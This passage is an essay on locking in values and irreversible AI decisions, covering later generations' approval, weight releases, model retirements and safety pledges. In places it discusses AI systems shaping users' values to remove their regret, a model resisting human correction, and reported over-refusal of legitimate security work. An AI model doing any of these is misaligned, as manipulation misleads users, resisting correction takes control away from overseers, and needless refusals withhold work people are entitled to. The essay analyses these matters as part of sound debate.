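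Because of this problem, later generations may disapprove of a decision without regretting it. Like Wallace's young mother, the woman in 2100 may judge the decision wrong and still be glad it happened, since she and her children would not exist without it. A forecaster who asked only whether people would wish the decision undone might predict no regret, even if nearly everyone would condemn the decision.

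Some philosophers respond by giving up the idea that a choice is wrong only if it is bad for someone. They compare how well people's lives go under each choice, whoever those people turn out to be. The simplest version ranks choices by everyone's total well-being. Parfit objected that it ranks an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose members flourish, if the enormous population's total is higher. Others still hold that a wrong must have a particular victim but deny that she must be worse off than she would otherwise have been. On this view, a government could wrong the woman by creating conditions in which she lacks something everyone is entitled to, such as a say in how she is governed.

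For locking in values, this last response seems the most useful. Neither the woman's complaint that dead people rule her nor her judgement that the lock-in was a mistake depends on comparing her life with one she might have had. The non-identity problem therefore mainly threatens the complaint that the lock-in harmed her. People who were already alive when the government decided can still complain that it harmed them, and there could be a great many of them if AI develops quickly.

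### When lock-in produces approval

MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship are much more likely to support it than to secretly hate it, because their rulers will have designed them to support it. Such rulers would not need to spy on their subjects, who would be certain never to rebel. He observes that people tend to imagine subjects who secretly hate the dictatorship instead.

A rule that counts predicted disapproval would then give the wrong answer. Suppose one government plans a lock-in that won't influence what people value, and 60% of later citizens will condemn it. A second government plans the same lock-in but will also shape everyone's values so that nobody ever condemns it. The rule favors the second plan and even gives the first government a reason to copy it. This is Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive again, applied to a population instead of a user. Similarly,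 a generation could use up the world's resources and avoid disapproval by teaching its children to want very little.

The children's contentment would not show that the generation had treated them well. If an AI service removed all its users' regret, they would be satisfied whether the service was good or bad. A council that was 50% confident that the service was good should therefore still be 50% confident after surveying the whole city.

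Approval can still count even when a decision helped to produce it. Every generation teaches its children values, and most children come to approve of some of them. People who oppose slavery today do so partly because of how their parents and teachers raised them. But they could have come to a different view of abolition, since they were able to read the old defences of slavery, compare free societies with slave societies, and argue with one another. By contrast, citizens designed to be incapable of doubting their ruler would approve of him whatever he did.

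Someone who judges lives only by how the people living them feel, as Bykvist does for prudence, might say that nothing has gone wrong if everyone is truly content. That position is consistent, but citing the citizens' approval cannot defend it, because the dispute is about whether their approval settles the matter. MacAskill also suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without too much pressure to think as their elders do. If so, a society that designed its children's values would lose the means of finding out that it was wrong, however happy its citizens were.

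### Asking what people would think after reflection

A natural fix is to ask what later people would think if they knew the relevant facts, could discuss them freely and had time to reflect. If the designed citizens would no longer love their ruler after learning that he had made them love him and hearing from people who lived under other governments, their hypothetical disapproval could count against the lock-in today, even though none of them would ever express it.

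This test works well where approval depends on false beliefs. It is less clear how to apply it to MacAskill's religious zealot, who has made himself unable to doubt. If he keeps that certainty while he reflects, he will endorse it. If the certainty is removed first, he no longer has the values the test was meant to examine. Applying the test therefore requires deciding which of his traits are his own and which are the effects of tampering.

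The procedure also reflects its designer's values. A liberal would probably require open debate and contact with many ways of life. A devout community might think that good judgement takes years of prayer and obedience, and that exposure to every rival view corrupts it. Both would choose conditions likely to confirm what they already believe. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is privileged reward, where the designer picks the state of mind whose scores count. Even a fair procedure could produce different results depending on where people started or which argument they heard first.

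The objection is right that no procedure is entirely neutral, but procedures need not be equally biased. The liberal and the devout community could agree that people should not reason from falsehoods about the constitution or be punished for reaching the wrong conclusion. They could also compare the results of several procedures. If later people would reject a lock-in under all of them, the case against it doesn't depend on choosing one. If the results differ, that is a reason not to lock in anything that only one procedure supports.

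Nobody can observe what people would think after ideal reflection, so someone has to estimate it. Studying communities outside the system's influence would help, much as the council could compare a district that has the AI service with one that doesn't. A worldwide lock-in would leave no such communities. And if governments relied on AI systems to predict the results of reflection, those systems' errors could be locked in too.

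The repaired test is still worth using, but it replaces a forecast of what later generations will say with a judgement about which of their opinions deserve respect. Anyone who uses it to argue against locking in values has to defend that judgement, and can't rely only on a prediction that later generations will disapprove.

### Should anything be locked in?

Refusing to lock in anything is risky too. MacAskill notes that a society that leaves its future open might later fall to fascism, and that allowing this can seem morally reckless. People who expect a later majority to persecute a minority have good reason to make persecution as difficult as they can.

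Predicted disapproval is no objection to locking in a rule against slavery. Suppose 70% of a future population would want to enslave the other 30% and would resent a constitution that stopped them. Their disapproval would show that the rule was needed. Jefferson's principle gives each generation the right to govern itself, but the 30% belong to that generation too, and the rule protects later people from one another as well as from earlier generations.

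Some rights also make later correction possible. Free speech, fair elections and the right to criticise the constitution let people discover that their ancestors were wrong about something and change it. A society may therefore have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values, which MacAskill has called a "lock-in paradox". Persson and Savulescu object that a society committed to tolerance has to put up with intolerant groups, one of which may eventually take over and lock in its own values. A constitution can reduce this danger by allowing these groups to hold their opinions while stopping them from silencing others, but the two will often be hard to separate.

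The people writing the list of basic rights may also be mistaken. If eighteenth-century lawmakers had locked in what they considered basic rights, some would have included the right to own slaves. This is a reason to keep the list short, to prefer rights that protect people's ability to object, and to make even those rights very hard to change but not impossible, since a later generation may understand them better. Human courts can be slow to abandon a rule but still do so eventually, while an AI system built never to abandon one would keep protecting a right even if it was a mistake.

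Critics of longtermism also worry that people who want to shape the distant future discount those who disagree with them today. Suppose a lock-in would lower the well-being of each of 8 billion living people by 1 unit, and that 8 trillion people will live later. If there is only a 1% chance that the lock-in would raise each later person's well-being by 1 unit, the expected gain is 80 billion units and the loss is 8 billion. On these figures, the lock-in would be worthwhile even if every living person opposed it.

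But the same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. If there is also a 2% chance that the lock-in would make each later person 1 unit worse off, the expected loss is 160 billion units and the plan is terrible. The decision then depends on the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance, over a period in which nobody can check the forecast. A longtermist can accept all this and conclude that her first priority should be to keep the future open, for the sake of both present and future people. The charge is stronger against someone confident enough in her forecast to override everyone else.

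Persson and Savulescu's own proposal illustrates the danger. They recommend moral enhancement, including by biological means, to reduce people's partiality towards themselves and those close to them, which they think stands in the way of protecting the future. Enhanced people might well agree that the treatment had improved them. But if it gave them the values by which they judged it, their agreement would be as weak as that of the designed citizens. People who object beforehand are judging by values the treatment hasn't changed, and their reasons can still be acted on.

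## How do AI developers and governments treat choices that are hard to reverse?

Developers and governments already make decisions about AI that are difficult or impossible to undo, though nobody has yet put an AI system in charge of enforcing a constitution. They mostly justify these decisions publicly by citing safety, competition and what customers want now. They less often cite predictions that people will later disapprove.

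### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A company that keeps them on its own servers can change the model, restrict it or switch it off. Once they are published, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall the copies or stop people from retraining them.

The French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. Earlier that month, in *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, Mistral said that cybersecurity experts, selected partners and state authorities would first test the model with fewer restrictions than the public had. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral planned to test for about three weeks. Mistral could still have cancelled the release during the testing, so it fits Arrow and Fisher's case for gathering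 information before an irreversible step, though Mistral did not justify it in those terms.

Some invented figures illustrate how much such a test can be worth. Suppose publishing a model is worth 10 if it proves fairly harmless and −90 if criminals make serious use of it, which has a 5% chance. Publishing immediately is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average. If testing would reveal the danger in half the cases where it exists, and the company would then cancel, the average rises to 0.95 × 10 − 0.025 × 90 = 7.25. The test adds nothing if the company would publish whatever the result. Mistral had already told customers to expect the weights by the end of the month, which would have made cancelling more awkward.

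When Mistral released the weights, it said it wanted to give people "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". It had also argued that other companies' models refuse legitimate security work, and that losing access to a model during a cyberattack can be dangerous. In one test, which asks a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it, Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused. Amazon (2026) gave a similar reason for publishing the weights of its Ergo model in December, saying customers had told it open weights put them in control.

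These reasons are about what customers want now, not what anyone will think later, but they depend on the release being irreversible. If the city council ran its benefits service on Large 4, Mistral could not take the model away or change how it behaved, so the council would have more freedom to change its mind.

Other people bear some of the risk of releasing Large 4's weights. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. But it tested the model as published, and someone with the weights can retrain it to refuse less, so the figure is better evidence about ordinary users than about determined criminals. If the release leads to a serious attack, the victims can object that they had no say in the release, and Mistral will be able to do little for them except make its next model safer.

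### Withdrawing a model people are attached to

Retiring a model ought to be much easier to reverse, since the developer can keep the weights and offer it again. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called suddenly withdrawing models that people depended on "a mistake". Willison (2025) records another post in which Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February.

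Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% also made claims about users' rights or their say in decisions, compared with about 15% of the others. The group is small, but the difference suggests that some people objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to losing the model.

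Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found the most activity around the final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said nothing else could adequately replace it. Only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Both studies looked at people who used the campaign's hashtag, so they can't show how typical these feelings were.

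The episode can be read as a deployment that became harder to reverse because people adapted to it. Removing GPT-4o fifteen months after its May 2024 release meant taking a companion away from some users, which holding it back before release would not have done. OpenAI (2026) gave a more practical account, saying it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred its warmth. By January its newer models had improved in these respects, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

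If the 0.1% figure includes people on the free plan, who did not get GPT-4o back, it understates how popular the model was among those who could choose it. Even 0.1% of the 800 million users that Daring Fireball mentions would be 800,000 people.

OpenAI did predict disapproval, writing that losing the model "will feel frustrating for some users", but it said that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use. It treated the frustration as a drawback that the benefits outweighed, not as a sign that the decision was wrong.

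In August 2025, Altman had come closer to treating later disapproval as a reason when he wrote about people's reliance on ChatGPT in general. In the text that Kellogg (2025) reproduces, he said OpenAI would be proud if people relied on ChatGPT heavily and their satisfaction with life rose over the years. It would be bad, he wrote, if they felt better after talking to it but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". The words in brackets leave open whether a person's earlier or later definition counts. A woman who has talked to GPT-4o every day for a year may now think her well-being includes talking to it, though two years ago the idea might have alarmed her.

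Even the retirement was only partly reversible for users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the retired models remain available through the API, the service that lets programmers build on them. But Wu reports that the API version matching the one in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February, and that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own GPT-4o. A copy may not have been enough for others. One person in Lai's study wrote of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

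Anthropic has adopted an inexpensive way to keep some of these choices open. In its commitments on retiring models, it promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so that it isn't "irreversibly closing any doors". This is a simple example of option value, because Anthropic can still bring a model back. The promise doesn't give users who miss a model any right to use it.

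### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was an attempt at precommitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the promise covered deployment as well as development. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

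Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that Anthropic explained the change by saying it had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but this had not happened. The company said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that a board member preferred flexible responses to tying the company "to the mast", as Ulysses was.

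Whether the argument works depends on how others would react to a pause. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if Anthropic stays in the lead, 5% if it pauses alone and a careless rival takes over, and 1% if its pause persuades the others to pause too. If *p* is the probability that they follow, pausing leaves a risk of *p* × 1% + (1 − *p*) × 5%. This is below 2% only if *p* is more than three-quarters, so on these invented figures Anthropic would need to be fairly confident that the others would follow before pausing. But *p* depends partly on how Anthropic behaves, because a company that drops its promise when rivals race ahead gives them less reason to believe that it, or anyone else, would keep a joint agreement.

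The change could reflect learning or time inconsistency. If Anthropic learned something by 2026 that it could not reasonably have expected in 2023, it might well have approved of the change back then. The lack of agreement in the industry may be an example, but anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not pause. If Anthropic had stated from the start what it would do in that case, it would have promised less, but people could have relied on the promise more. The new policy includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

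Unlike Ulysses, Anthropic was free to change its own rules. Its published version list shows three further revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy by the end of May 2026. The company could in principle restore its old promise at any time, but regaining people's trust would be harder. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now gave no weight to any laboratory's safety commitments.

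Anthropic's published argument is about danger and doesn't address whether people will later approve. Critics did disapprove in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The statement is hard to use as evidence of any particular mistake because the signers may have objected to different things.

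### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

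The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length. A postponement much shorter than the delay would be expected if Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, as Amodei said it would, and other developers carry on as before.

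The value of the six-week delay depends mainly on what Anthropic does with the time. If the company fixes a security weakness that would have let someone steal the new model's weights, it will have prevented an irreversible theft by waiting a short time. If it learns and fixes nothing, it will have made the same decision in January that it could have made in November. Because the delay is easy to reverse, it is a much weaker commitment than the one Anthropic abandoned, but Anthropic is more likely to keep it.

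### Written principles for AI systems

Developers also have to decide how cautious their AI systems should be. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, tells Claude that it should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. During the present phase of AI development, this means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The constitution also treats harm as worse if it can't be reversed, and urges great caution about giving AI systems power that people could not take back.

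This is close to the argument for option value. If people can correct a model with flawed values, the flaw may be temporary, but if the model resists correction, the flaw may last. A model with good values loses something by accepting correction, because people will sometimes correct it wrongly. Anthropic in effect accepts that loss in case people later want to change the values it has given Claude. The constitution's argument is about error, so describing it as a concern with later disapproval is an interpretation. The argument for oversight would still apply even if nobody ever noticed or regretted the mistakes of a model with flawed values.

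OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its guide to model behaviour, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, preventing harm, honesty, human agency and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what they value.

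Valuing human agency doesn't obviously settle whether Alice's assistant should order the burger she once told it to refuse. Refusing would respect her ability to make plans and keep to them, while ordering it would respect her ability to change her mind. On a natural reading, the newer instruction ordinarily takes priority, with some room for the assistant to ask whether she really means it. That default would be sensible for burgers but less so for something she couldn't undo, such as deleting ten years of photographs after an argument, when the assistant could easily ask her again the next day.

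### Laws, declarations and public opinion

Governments have considered much stronger measures than a six-week delay. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far more capable than people. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause the development of advanced AI.

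Supporters could argue that a ban is the more reversible choice, because a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary vote, while legislation could not remove a superintelligent system that had escaped human control. This argument has some force, but repeal would not undo all of the ban's effects. By then, research teams would have broken up, other countries might have moved ahead, and people who could have benefited from the technology might have died.

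The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, by contrast, commits its signers to very little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers can easily change course later, but mainly because the declaration does so little to stop anyone from making an irreversible choice now.

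Public opinion in the United States favours slower AI development. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both main parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly.

The poll measures present disapproval, so nobody has to forecast it or decide how much a later self should count. Someone who counts only present preferences has at least as much reason to take the poll seriously as someone who also counts future ones. But the poll doesn't show what people would give up for slower progress, or whether they would still disapprove in ten years if AI development went well. People can also think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a ban.

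### The people delay would harm

Delay can also harm people. A hospital might suffer an attack that a better model would have helped it prevent, and Mistral uses this risk as part of its case for releasing a model that doesn't refuse defensive work. A patient might die a year before an AI system finds a treatment for her disease. Her family could later judge that a pause was wrong, and they would have as much right to object as anyone harmed by a reckless release.

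About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, or about 16,000 a day. If Anthropic's training delay postponed that benefit by two and a half days, the middle of the range forecast for dangerous capabilities, about 41,000 more people would die. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by more than about 0.0005 percentage points. If a ban postponed the benefit by ten years, 60 million more people would die, and the ban would save lives on average only if it reduced that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points.

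The assumption that AI would prevent a tenth of deaths is a guess, and the thresholds change in proportion to it. The calculation also counts only people alive today. Giving weight to all the generations that extinction would prevent would justify a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely, or doubts that a delay would make it less likely, would reject even a short delay.

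Predicted disapproval is a poor way to settle this disagreement because it omits the people with the strongest complaint. If AI development pauses, those who die for lack of a treatment will not be there to condemn the pause, and their families may never know that a treatment was close. If development continues and AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to regret it. Anyone comparing the two choices therefore has to count the deaths directly.
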